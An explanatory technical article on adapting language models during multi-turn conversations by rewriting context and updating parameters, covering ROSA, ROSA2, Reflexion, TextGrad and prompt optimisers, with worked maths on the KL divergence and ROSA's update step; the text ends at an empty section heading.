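# Adapting language models to a user over several turns by changing context and parameters

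## Background: context, parameters and feedback over a conversation

Test-time adaptation means changing an AI system while someone is using it, rather than in training beforehand. In a conversation with a language model, a change usually follows an answer that the user rejects. Suppose a librarian asks a model for a notice that the library will close early on Friday. The model writes three formal paragraphs, and the librarian replies "no, try again". The second attempt is one long paragraph with an apology for the inconvenience, and the librarian gives the same reply. The third is a single sentence giving the closing time, and the librarian accepts it.

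That conversation has three turns, each made up of one answer by the model and the user's reaction to it. A binary reward is +1 if the user accepts the answer and −1 if the user rejects it, so the librarian's rewards are −1, −1 and +1. The librarian wanted something short and unapologetic but never said so. This is a latent preference, and the only evidence for it is the two rejections. The acceptable set of a request is all the answers the user would accept. For a notice the set is large, because many different sentences would be equally acceptable, while for a sum it may contain only one number.

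The context is all the text the model reads before it answers, including instructions, earlier turns, feedback and, by the third turn, its own two rejected notices. The parameters, or weights, are the learned numbers inside the model. Together, the context $x$ and the parameters $\theta$ determine the policy $\pi(y \mid x, \theta)$, which is the probability the model gives to each possible answer $y$. Each answer is a random draw from the policy, so a second try can differ from the first even if $x$ and $\theta$ stay the same. The probabilities themselves change only if $x$ or $\theta$ changes. Context refinement changes only $x$, by rewriting the instruction or feedback, perhaps to add "one sentence, no apology". A parameter update changes only $\theta$, by adjusting some of its numbers.

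Updating all of a large model's parameters between two messages would be slow and hard to undo. Most methods therefore freeze the original model and train an adapter, a small set of added parameters that the system can remove later. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For example, a layer that turns 4,096 inputs into scores for 150,000 possible word pieces has about 614 million weights. A rank-one LoRA adapter adds to this weight matrix the product of one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 150,000, so training changes only about 154,000 numbers.

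To say whether a change helped, researchers need a distance between policies, and the usual choice is the KL divergence. For two policies $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

Suppose the model can write only a long notice or a short one, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The librarian's ideal policy gives them probabilities 0 and 1. The divergence of the model from that ideal is $1 \times \ln(1/0.2)$, about 1.61. If an update moves the model to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence falls to $\ln(1/0.4)$, about 0.92, and it would reach zero if the model always wrote the short notice. The same formula measures how far the update moved the model from its original policy, which is $0.6\ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4\ln(0.4/0.2)$, or about 0.10. Adaptation methods aim to reduce the divergence from the user's ideal policy while keeping the divergence from the original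 model small. The order of the two policies in the formula matters, because if the librarian's policy came second, the first divergence would be infinite, since the model gives some probability to the long notice and the librarian's policy gives it none.

### The adaptation loop

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) named this setting test-time policy adaptation for multi-turn interactions (T²PAM) in *Test-Time Policy Adaptation for Enhanced Multi-Turn Interactions with LLMs*. Their algorithm, ROSA (Optimum-Referenced One-Step Adaptation), changes only parameters. The model first samples an answer from its current policy. The user, or a program standing in for the user, then returns a reward and usually some text. If the reward is −1, ROSA computes a target policy that gives the rejected answer less probability and moves a small set of parameters towards it in one step. The model then tries again.

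In the main experiments, the loop stops when a checker confirms a correct answer or after ten turns. The adaptation then resets before the next problem. The unmodified model therefore makes the first attempt at each problem, so this kind of adaptation cannot raise first-turn accuracy, the share of problems solved before any feedback. Wei and colleagues report accuracy as the share of problems solved at any point within the ten turns, which is not directly comparable with an ordinary benchmark score, where a model gets one try.

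Some experiments depart from this protocol. In tests of adaptation to hidden personal preferences, the conversation runs for all ten turns regardless of the scores, and the reset happens between simulated people. One coding experiment keeps the updates from one task to the next.

"Parameters only" means that ROSA updates the parameters without rewriting the text in the context. The context still changes from turn to turn, because the system appends each rejected answer and a stock message, by default "Wrong answer, please rethink and try another way of thinking!". The unadapted baseline gets the same messages, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the parameter update reasonably well.

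### Where the binary reward comes from

On a maths benchmark, ROSA's reward comes from a short program that looks for a final answer inside a box (a formatting command that the model should use for its result), compares it with the known solution, and returns +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. A correct answer therefore also gets −1 if it isn't boxed. In Wei and colleagues' worked example, the task is to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. The baseline's first response reaches the right answer, (3, π/2), but breaks off, apparently before boxing it, and the loop continues as if the mathematics were wrong. The baseline's second response reaches the same answer and includes the remark that "the user initially thought it was wrong".

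A chat product can collect the same kind of signal with a thumbs-down button. This needs no reference solution, but a click doesn't record why the user disliked the response. The librarian's click would have looked the same if the notice had named the wrong day.

Feedback can also come from a judge model, a second language model that grades the first. One of the judges in the ROSA experiments is given the problem, the answer and the ideal solution, and returns any score from −1 to 1. Because it has the ideal solution, it stands in for an unusually well-informed user. Unlike a binary reward, its score can give partial credit for a sound method with an arithmetic slip, so a positive score no longer means the task is finished. In a variant with five grades, Wei and colleagues keep a separate answer checker to decide when to stop.

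In most real conversations, the only feedback is the user's next message. *Words & Weights* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the paper that introduced ROSA2, describes such messages as often vague, incomplete or partly wrong. ROSA2 has to turn the message into both a reward and a clearer instruction for the next attempt. In the paper's benchmark experiments, however, the reward comes from matching known answers or running unit tests. The simulated user also knows the solution, whereas a person asking for help with a maths problem usually does not.

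### How well models recover without adaptation

The case for adapting a model rests on evidence that an unadapted one recovers badly from a poor start. The best-known study, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs at 20 an hour if 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then says in separate messages how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, including writing code, database queries and summaries, with ten runs of every conversation and more than 200,000 conversations in total.

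Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, losing an average of 39% of its single-turn score. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths. The paper's introduction gives a drop from 90% to 65%, which must be a different average, since 25 points off 90 is a loss of 28%. When all the pieces were sent in a single message, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so splitting the instructions had not destroyed information. The scoring also favoured the longer conversations. Laban and colleagues explain in the version published at ICLR 2026 that a model could attempt an answer at every turn and got credit for the best one.

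Most of the loss was in consistency. Laban and colleagues define aptitude as a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same instruction, and unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by about 15%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still solve the task on a good run, but their bad runs scored much lower. The causes they identify include models giving full answers too early, based on guesses about what the user had not yet said, and later relying too much on those wrong answers. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

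In one of their smaller experiments, the simulated user restated every piece in one message at the end of the conversation and let the model try once more. GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it was 90.9 when the model received the same pieces in a fresh conversation. The model had all the information it needed in both cases, so the earlier exchange still in its context, including its own failed attempts, seems to have lowered the score by about 14 points.

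These models are now old. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) gave the study one of the conference's two top awards and mention a discussion of its "dated models", but they consider the conclusions still relevant. Before the award in April 2026, Laban's team had already repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's February 2026 news report, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

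A later study, *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), let the simulated user revise or redirect the request as well as reveal it, and found substantial drops in performance across model families. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) describes a more specific fault, in which frontier models keep treating content as current after it no longer applies. The losses look smaller in *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of follow-up requests to models that use tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up, while GPT-5.4-mini started lower and lost only 2.1 points. The benchmark does not give its judge the tool results from earlier requests, so the grading may account for part of these declines.

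Researchers disagree about the cause of the problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and they reduce the drop in performance with a mediator that rewrites the user's input. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, instead change the parameters before the model is used. They train it to behave the same way when a task arrives piece by piece as when it sees the whole task at once, which brings models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to between 92 and 100% of their single-turn performance. If rewriting the input and retraining the model both help with the same failure, the success of either method is weak evidence about the cause.

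None of this quite matches the librarian's situation. The user in Laban's experiment supplies new facts at each turn and never has to reject anything, whereas ROSA's simulated user rejects answers and supplies no facts. Wei and colleagues tested that harder case by counting how many maths problems each model newly solved at each turn after an initial failure. Without adaptation, models made most corrections on the first retry, and the count often fell to zero or close to it by the third or fourth. With ROSA, they kept solving new problems between the fifth and tenth.

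The falling count is partly expected, because the easier problems are solved and leave the pool first. The model also kept solving some problems in later turns. Without adaptation, Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, went from 19.4% solved at turn 5 to 25.0% at turn 10. The same paper gives stronger evidence of a problem. At least for this model, retrying with its rejected answers in view was worse than starting afresh. It reached 26.0% on the MATH benchmark of competition problems after ten turns of conversation, compared with 36.4% when it generated ten separate answers and the best was selected.

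### From ROSA to ROSA2

Wei and colleagues posted the first version of ROSA on 30 September 2025 and presented it as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on multi-turn interactions that year. ROSA2, by a team with most of the same members, followed as a preprint in March 2026 and appeared at ICML in Seoul that summer. The current version of the ROSA paper, its fourth, dates from 27 October 2026 and is therefore more recent than the published ROSA2 paper.

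A bare −1 does not show whether the model misunderstood the request or was unable to carry it out, and this question led from ROSA to ROSA2. ROSA updates the parameters in both cases, which Wei and colleagues came to regard as a mistake. They reasoned that an update computed from an ambiguous request can fit the ambiguity, while a clearer request is of little use to a model that lacks the skill. ROSA2 therefore combines ROSA's parameter update, which they call "Weights", with a step that rewrites the user's feedback, which they call "Words". The ICML summary for general readers compares this rewriting to a translator's work.

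They also make a stronger claim, that the two changes are "not merely additive but profoundly synergistic". Suppose rewriting alone adds 10 points of accuracy and updating alone adds 12. If together they add 15, the methods are complementary, because the pair beats the better of the two. They are superadditive only if the pair adds more than 22, the sum of the separate gains.

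## Rewriting the context after each rejection

If a model's parameters stay frozen, it can learn from a rejection only through text it reads before the next attempt. The unadapted baseline in the ROSA experiments adds only the rejected answer and a stock message to the conversation. Better methods have a language model write an explanation of why the attempt failed.

### Notes on failure

In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), a model writes notes to itself after failed attempts at a task. An evaluator scores each attempt, often only as pass or fail. After a fail, a second call to a language model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier notes, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The first model then retries the task with this note in its context. Shinn and colleagues usually keep only the last one to three notes so that the context doesn't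 overflow.

In one task, set in a text-only simulation of a household, the model has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first trial it finds a mug beside a lamp on desk 1, but then goes to desk 2 and twice tries to switch on a lamp that isn't there. In its note, the model attributes the failure to not looking for the lamp first, and records that the lamp is on desk 1. On the second trial it goes to desk 1, still takes the mug first, turns on the lamp and succeeds. The note's explanation is doubtful, since the model succeeded without following it, but the note also gave the lamp's location, which was the one fact the model needed.

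Over 12 trials, this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks, while the same agent without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials. On questions that draw on several Wikipedia passages, writing a note raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than only showing the model its previous attempt. This gain is encouraging, given how badly the small model in the ROSA experiments did when it was shown its own rejected answers.

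How much a note helps depends on how accurate the verdict behind it is. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt and 68% with Reflexion, in which it wrote its own tests, ran them and wrote notes on the failures. It solved 60% with tests but no notes, and only 52% with notes but no tests, because without tests it couldn't tell when a program was already correct and kept editing it. Tests that pass incorrect programs also lower scores. On a set of Python problems where 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, Reflexion scored 77.1%, against 80.1% for GPT-4 alone.

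### Textual gradients

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) splits writing the note into separate steps, so that the same procedure can edit any text, including a prompt, an answer or a program. To improve a prompt, the system first produces an answer and evaluates it. A critic model receives the answer and the evaluation and generates suggestions for improving the answer. It then receives the prompt and those suggestions, and generates suggestions for changing the prompt. A final model call uses these to rewrite the prompt.

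The critic's explanation is the "textual gradient". The name comes from gradient descent, the standard way to train parameters:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss (a number that measures error), $\alpha$ is the step size, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$ lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. In TextGrad the matching step is $x_{\text{new}} = \text{LLM}(x, \text{criticism})$. The criticism is advice in words, not a derivative. It has no size, nobody has calculated how following it would change the loss, and it can be wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their "gradient" a metaphor.

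Advice can still work well. In one TextGrad example, accuracy was 77.8% with a starting prompt to think step by step, and 91.9% with an edited prompt to list each item with its quantity, add up the list and double-check the count. On hard LeetCode problems, where TextGrad edits the program instead of the prompt, GPT-4o solved 23% unaided, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested the gradient metaphor by giving the critic deliberately wrong reference answers. A real gradient would pull the model towards those answers. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three reasoning benchmarks, they found no significant drop in test accuracy, and the model did not learn to reproduce the wrong answers even after ten passes over them. Their best explanation is that the rewritten prompts mostly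 contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or to keep answers short, and rarely anything drawn from a particular question. The tests could have missed a small effect. If the explanation is right, a wrong diagnosis may do little harm on a benchmark, where general advice helps a lot. It matters more for the librarian, because general advice would not cover a dislike of apologies.

### Learning from a better and a worse answer

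*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, TPO, that gives the critic more information. The model writes five answers to the same request. A reward model, a separate network that predicts how people would rate an answer, scores all five. The language model then reads the best and the worst, explains why one beat the other, turns the explanation into suggestions and writes five new answers. After two rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring answer from any round.

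Li and colleagues applied TPO to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no preference training. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 44.1% to 69.7%, while Meta's preference-trained version scored 59.0%. That comparison favors TPO, which generates 15 answers and uses a reward model to choose among them. A fairer baseline is to sample many answers and keep the one that the reward model scores highest. With 15 answers, TPO won 65.2% of comparisons against the best of 30 and 57.5% against the best of 60, so the critiques seem to help beyond sampling and selection alone.

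The critic has an example of a better answer, but a user who has rejected everything so far provides none. The reward model also represents the preferences of people in general, so it would probably have given a good score to a polite apology for closing early.

### From a complaint to an instruction

ROSA2 applies TextGrad to the user's next message. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the user replies "This is not what I meant; make it more practical". The critic uses this reply and the rejected answer, which was abstract, to produce a much more detailed instruction for the next attempt. The instruction is roughly that the user wants a concrete answer about implementation, with step-by-step operational details and fewer high-level claims.

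Only part of that instruction came from the user. "Practical" could also mean cheap, or possible with two members of staff. If the librarian had made the same complaint about ideas for a summer reading programme, the critic's instruction would have produced a detailed plan, perhaps for a programme the library couldn't afford. In another of Wei and colleagues' examples, the user writes, "No, the tone is off and the answer still feels wrong", which could be an objection to the style, the facts or both. The critic's instruction covers both by calling for a more concise and neutral answer and a check of the factual claim.

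A bare rejection gives even less information. ROSA2 still has the critic write a corrective instruction from the rejected answer and the conversation, but for the librarian's three formal paragraphs, the critic would have to guess whether the problem was length, tone or content, based on what people usually dislike. If it settles on "too cold", the next notice may well include an apology, as the librarian's second one did.

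A wrong guess by the critic can also persist, because ROSA2's algorithm replaces the user's message in the conversation history with the refined instruction, and later attempts read the mistake as if the user had asked for it. The critic is the base model itself. This keeps the comparison with other methods fair, but a model that misread the request may misread the complaint in the same way. For example, if a correct answer on a maths benchmark is rejected because it wasn't boxed, the critic may look for a mathematical error that doesn't exist.

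Melcer and colleagues traced how a critic's wrong guess became a false instruction. The task was a logic puzzle about who is lying, where the right answer is occasionally "unknown". The model had answered "unknown" for all three characters. The critic said that all three were telling the truth, although the status of one could not be determined. The next steps turned this into an instruction that such puzzles always have definite answers. The instruction raised the test score because "unknown" is usually wrong on that benchmark, but it would hurt users who brought the model a truly undecidable puzzle.

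One remedy is to check the critique before using it. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a step that splits the critic's reasoning into parts, generates alternatives and takes a majority vote. This raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% but required about six extra model calls on average.

Another approach is to collect better evidence. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduced CIPHER, a method for users who correct a draft instead of rejecting it. A language model compares the draft with the edited version and writes a short description of the user's apparent preference, which the system stores with the document. For a new request, the system finds the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents, merges them and uses the result to write the next draft. In tests with GPT-4 simulating the user, CIPHER's summaries and emails needed less editing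 than the baselines' did. If the librarian had deleted the apology, the edit would have made the problem mostly clear. The librarian could also read and correct the stored description, which isn't possible with the numbers in an adapter.

### When a rewrite has a usable signal

Prompt optimisers look for one prompt that works across a whole task, so they can test each rewrite on many examples. *GEPA* (Genetic-Pareto, 2025) keeps a pool of prompts. Each round, it picks one and runs it on a few training examples. A model reads the full record of those attempts, with feedback on each, and proposes a rewrite. If the rewrite does better on the same examples, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. GEPA picks from the prompts that do best on particular examples, not just those with the best average, so a prompt that is mediocre overall can still be picked if it solves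 one hard problem. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best overall validation score.

The candidate that scores best on a validation set may do so by luck. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with DeepSeek V4 Flash on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The best of nine candidates gained 1.3 points on 100 validation examples but lost 0.8 points on new questions. The researchers estimate the gain to expect from luck alone as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the score differences, $k$ the number of candidates and $n$ the number of examples. In this experiment, the estimate is $18.1 \times \sqrt{2\ln 9}/\sqrt{100}$, or about 3.8 points.

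Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, asked more generally when a difference between prompts is visible at all. Suppose $N$ prompts have true success rates $p_1, \dots, p_N$ on one question, with average $\bar p$, and the system estimates each rate from $M$ answers, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The expected variance of the estimated rates is $L + D$, where $L$ comes from luck in sampling answers and $D$ from real differences between the prompts:

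$$L = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i} p_i\,(1-p_i), \qquad D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\,(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

If two prompts have success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 and each produces one answer, $L$ is 0.1225 and $D$ is 0.0025, so the effect of luck is 49 times that of the real difference. With 100 answers each, $L$ falls to about 0.0012, and it starts to become clear which prompt is better. A conversation provides only one answer per rewrite, so a success right after a small improvement to the prompt is weak evidence that the improvement caused it.

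Larger differences show up with far fewer answers. If adding "one sentence, no apology" raises the librarian's chance of accepting a notice from 0.05 to 0.9, then with one answer from each context, $L$ is about 0.034 and $D$ is about 0.181, so the real difference dominates. Context refinement should therefore have a better signal for preferences about form than for hard maths.

Gao and colleagues found the same contrast in their benchmarks. Scores on IFBench, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, varied a lot with the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before each request). Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, varied mostly by chance. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GEPA raised the IFBench score from 35.03% to 39.12% but barely changed the AIME 2025 score, which went from 47.03% to 46.87%.

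Training on more AIME questions made the results worse, because different prompts work best on different questions and these differences cancel out. The p1 method keeps only the few questions on which the choice of prompt matters most. It then trains a second copy of the model to write system prompts for those questions, while the answering model stays frozen. Training on just two questions from AIME 2024 raised accuracy on AIME 2025 to 54.01%, while training on all 30 gave 47.24%. The winning prompt is an instruction to write an unedited stream of thought, including dead ends and doubts. Accuracy depended heavily on which questions were used, though. Training on another pair gave only 50.10%, and training on a single question gave 44.95%.

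### The claimed ceiling

Wei and colleagues argue that rewriting the context eventually stops improving results, because text cannot give a frozen model an ability it lacks. In their experiment with Qwen3-8B on the MATH benchmark, accuracy levelled off by about turn 5 when they adapted only the prompt, and began to rise again when they froze the prompt and updated the parameters instead. This is one of their main reasons for combining the two methods.

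Giummarra and colleagues define a model's headroom on a task as $H = s_{\max} - s_{\text{base}}$, where $s_{\text{base}}$ is its present score and $s_{\max}$ is the best score that any change of text could produce. No text-only method can gain more than $H$. But nobody can measure $s_{\max}$ without trying every possible text, so a plateau may only mean that the search failed to find a better text. On AIME, for example, GEPA and training on all 30 questions both stalled near 47%, which looked like the limit for the 4-billion-parameter model until a different search found a prompt that scored 54%.

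A low starting score doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. *promptolution* (Zehle, Heiß and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts with nearly the same meaning for the same school maths problems. Llama-3.3-70B scored 37.6% with one and 53.8% with the other.

Current prompt optimisers have had mixed results. GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that trains the parameters, by up to 20% with up to 35 times fewer attempts, so on those tasks changing the text could achieve more than parameter training had. In October 2026 Giummarra and colleagues reported that GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH-500, and Qwen3.8-27B from 82.8% to 90.4%. They attribute DeepSeek's gain mainly to complete, correctly formatted answers, which is hardly a new ability. For Qwen, more of the completed answers were correct. Neither model improved on HotpotQA, where GEPA returned Qwen's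 starting prompt unchanged.

Text can also supply knowledge. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes GEPA prompts that roughly doubled in length as they accumulated advice, including when to use Eisenstein's criterion, a test for whether a polynomial can be factored. Who writes the advice also matters. In *P^2O* (2026), which combines GEPA with reinforcement learning, prompts from a stronger model drew out reasoning that the weaker model could not yet produce on its own. ROSA2's critic is the base model, so its instructions can bring up something the model has already learned or pass on what the user said, but they can't add a fact that neither the model nor the user has.

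The best evidence that rewriting the context can only help so much comes from weak models, which may not be able to use the advice at all. With Reflexion, StarChat-beta, an early open model, stayed at 26% on Python problems. Under TPO, the reward-model scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama fell with each round. The best p1 prompt added 1.4 points on AIME 2025 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compared with 7 for the larger model. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the prompt-only baseline in the ROSA2 experiments gains a lot even with a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

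Missing knowledge also limits ROSA2, even though it updates both context and parameters. Wei and colleagues report that it stalls on multilingual competition maths and on programming tasks that need little-known software libraries, and they attribute this to gaps in the base model's knowledge. For the libraries, at least, adding a page of documentation to the context may fix the problem, since it would supply information that neither the critic nor a reward of −1 can provide.

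## Updating the parameters after each rejection

ROSA uses each rejection to compute a target policy, then solves for the parameter change that should move the model towards it.

### From a rejection to a target policy

Let $\pi_{k-1}$ be the policy that produced the answer at turn $k$. Wei and colleagues take their objective from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat models on people's judgements. The new policy $\pi$ should have a high expected reward without moving far from the old one:

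$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k-1})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the new policy is penalized for moving away from the old one. A smaller $\beta$ allows the policy to change more to increase the reward.

The maximum has an exact formula. Define a policy $\pi^*$ by multiplying each answer's old probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by whatever number $Z$ makes the results add up to 1:

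$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{k-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $\pi=\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

Computing $\pi^*$ would take a reward for every possible answer, and ROSA has a reward for only one. It therefore gives every other answer a reward of zero. If the answer $y_k$ had probability $p$ and received reward $r_k$, the target becomes

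$$\tilde\pi(y_k)=\frac{p\,e^{r_k/\beta}}{Z},\qquad \tilde\pi(y)=\frac{\pi_{k-1}(y)}{Z}\;\;\text{for } y\neq y_k,\qquad Z=1-\left(1-e^{r_k/\beta}\right)p$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the librarian rejects a notice that had probability 0.20. Since $e^{-1}$ is about 0.368, $Z$ is $1-0.632\times0.20$, or about 0.874. The probability of the rejected notice falls to $0.20\times0.368/0.874$, about 0.084, and the probability of every other answer rises by a factor of $1/0.874$, about 1.14. If the model writes the same notice again and the librarian rejects it, its probability falls to about 0.033. If the librarian had accepted the notice the first time, its probability would have risen from 0.20 to about 0.40.

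The target raises the probability of the short notice that the librarian wants by a factor of 1.14, but it does the same for a copy of the rejected notice with one word changed, because it doesn't account for similarity between answers. If the model could match the target exactly, the librarian would have to reject every long notice separately. ROSA can learn about long notices in general only in the second stage, where answers share parameters and changing the probability of one also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

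### From the target to new parameters

In the second stage, ROSA aims only at the probability of the rejected answer. A small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ changes $p$ by roughly $J\Delta\theta$, where $J$ is a row of numbers giving the rate at which $p$ changes with each adjustable parameter. ROSA wants this to equal the gap between target and present value, $d=\tildeπ(y_k)-p$, which is about −0.116 in the example. That is one equation with thousands of unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Wei and colleagues write it in least-squares form:

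$$(J^{\top}J)\,\Delta\theta=J^{\top}d$$

For an adapter with 154,000 parameters, the matrix $J^{\top}J$ would have about 24 billion entries. ROSA avoids building it by using the conjugate gradient method, which improves a guess in rounds and needs only the product of the matrix and a vector $v$ in each round. Automatic differentiation can compute that product by first finding the single number $Jv$ and then multiplying $J^{\top}$ by it.

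With only one rejected answer, the solver has very little to do. $J$ has one row, so a solver that starts from zero reaches the solution in a single round:

$$\Delta\theta=\frac{d}{\|J\|^2}\,J^{\top}$$

For example, with two adjustable parameters and $J = (0.3, 0.4)$, $\|J\|^2$ is 0.25 and the update is about (−0.139, −0.186). Multiplying $J$ by this update gives $0.3\times(-0.139)+0.4\times(-0.186)$, or about −0.116, as required. So ROSA's update is a gradient step that lowers the probability of the rejected answer, and a formula sets the length of the step.

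### Where the update goes

ROSA has two versions, and both act at the end of the model. By then, the network has turned the text so far into a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers. The output layer multiplies this list by a large matrix to get a score for every word piece, and these scores determine how likely each piece is to come next.

In one version, ROSA trains a rank-one LoRA adapter on the output layer. The adapter adds $s\,(h\cdot a)\,b$ to the word-piece scores, where $h$ is the hidden state, $a$ is the adapter's column, $b$ is its row and $s$ is a fixed scale. The row $b$ contains one number per word piece for how much to favour or discourage it. The hidden state can scale or reverse these adjustments, but can't change their relative sizes.

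In the other version, ROSA adds a vector $v$ to the hidden state and leaves the output layer unchanged. If $W$ is the output matrix, the scores change by $Wv$. With one vector for the whole answer, this change is the same at every point in the text, so it can make words of apology less likely everywhere but can't make them less likely only in notices.

Neither version changes the earlier layers, where the model processes the problem. The adjustment can still affect later words, because each word the model generates becomes part of its input. If "wait" becomes more likely than "therefore", the rest of a solution may change. But it is hard to see how a fixed adjustment to word scores could enable a model to do algebra it couldn't do before.

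The simpler version, which uses a hidden-state vector, also does about as well as the adapter. Wei and colleagues report that on the MATH benchmark, Qwen3-0.6B scores 50.8% with the vector and 50.2% with the adapter, and Qwen3-8B scores 65.8% with either. ROSA therefore probably draws out abilities that the model already has. Wei and colleagues conclude the same about ROSA2, although they also describe its parameter updates as enhancing "intrinsic" capability.

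### The guarantees and their premises

Wei and colleagues prove three theorems about how far the model is from the user's ideal policy, $\pi_{\text{user}}$. Theorem 2 covers a single rejection (Theorem 1 is the formula for $\pi^*$). With $C=1-e^{-1/\beta}$, it states that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\tilde\pi_k)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\tilde\pi_{k-1})\;\le\;-C\,p$$

The theorem assumes that the rejection is reliable (the user's ideal policy never produces the rejected answer) and that the update is exact (the model's new policy equals the target). The update then divides the probability of every answer the user might want by $Z$, so the divergence falls by exactly $-\ln Z = -\ln(1-Cp)$, which is at least $Cp$. For the notice with probability 0.20, the true reduction is 0.135 and the theorem's lower bound is 0.126.

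The first premise matters a lot. If the user's ideal policy gives the rejected answer probability $q$, the change in divergence becomes $\ln Z+q/\beta$. In the example, the update moves the model further from the user's ideal policy whenever $q$ exceeds 0.135. This could easily happen if a librarian clicks the wrong button.

A strict checker can also reject a correct answer. In the polar-coordinates example, the first response under ROSA reaches the correct value and still gets −1. That response is bad for a user who insists on a boxed answer but good for a student who wants to know the coordinates, so whether Theorem 2 applies depends on which of them $\pi_{\text{user}}$ describes. ROSA's third response includes a section headed "Final Answer", which improves the presentation, but the mathematics was correct from the start.

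Theorem 3 adds up the guaranteed reductions over $K$ reliable rejections:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\tilde\pi_K)\;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\pi_0)-C\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy and $p_k$ is the probability of the answer rejected at turn $k$, just before its rejection. The remark below the theorem correctly describes this result as progress towards the acceptable set. The paper's abstract calls it convergence to the user's preference, which is too strong. An exact update multiplies the probabilities of all the answers that the user hasn't rejected by the same factor, so it can never make one acceptable answer more likely relative to another.

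Theorem 4 drops the premise of an exact update. It assumes instead that the log-probabilities are smooth, meaning that their gradients don't change faster than some rate $L$ as the parameters change, and it adds the resulting errors to the bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\pi_K)\;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{user}}\,\|\,\pi_0)-C\sum_k p_k+\frac{L}{2}\sum_k\|\Delta\theta_k\|^2+\sum_k\epsilon_k$$

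The term $\epsilon_k$ bounds how badly the linear equation fits the target. A turn is guaranteed to make progress only if $C\,p_k$ is larger than $\epsilon_k+\frac{L}{2}\|\Delta\theta_k\|^2$. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish that this holds for every update.

### Long answers

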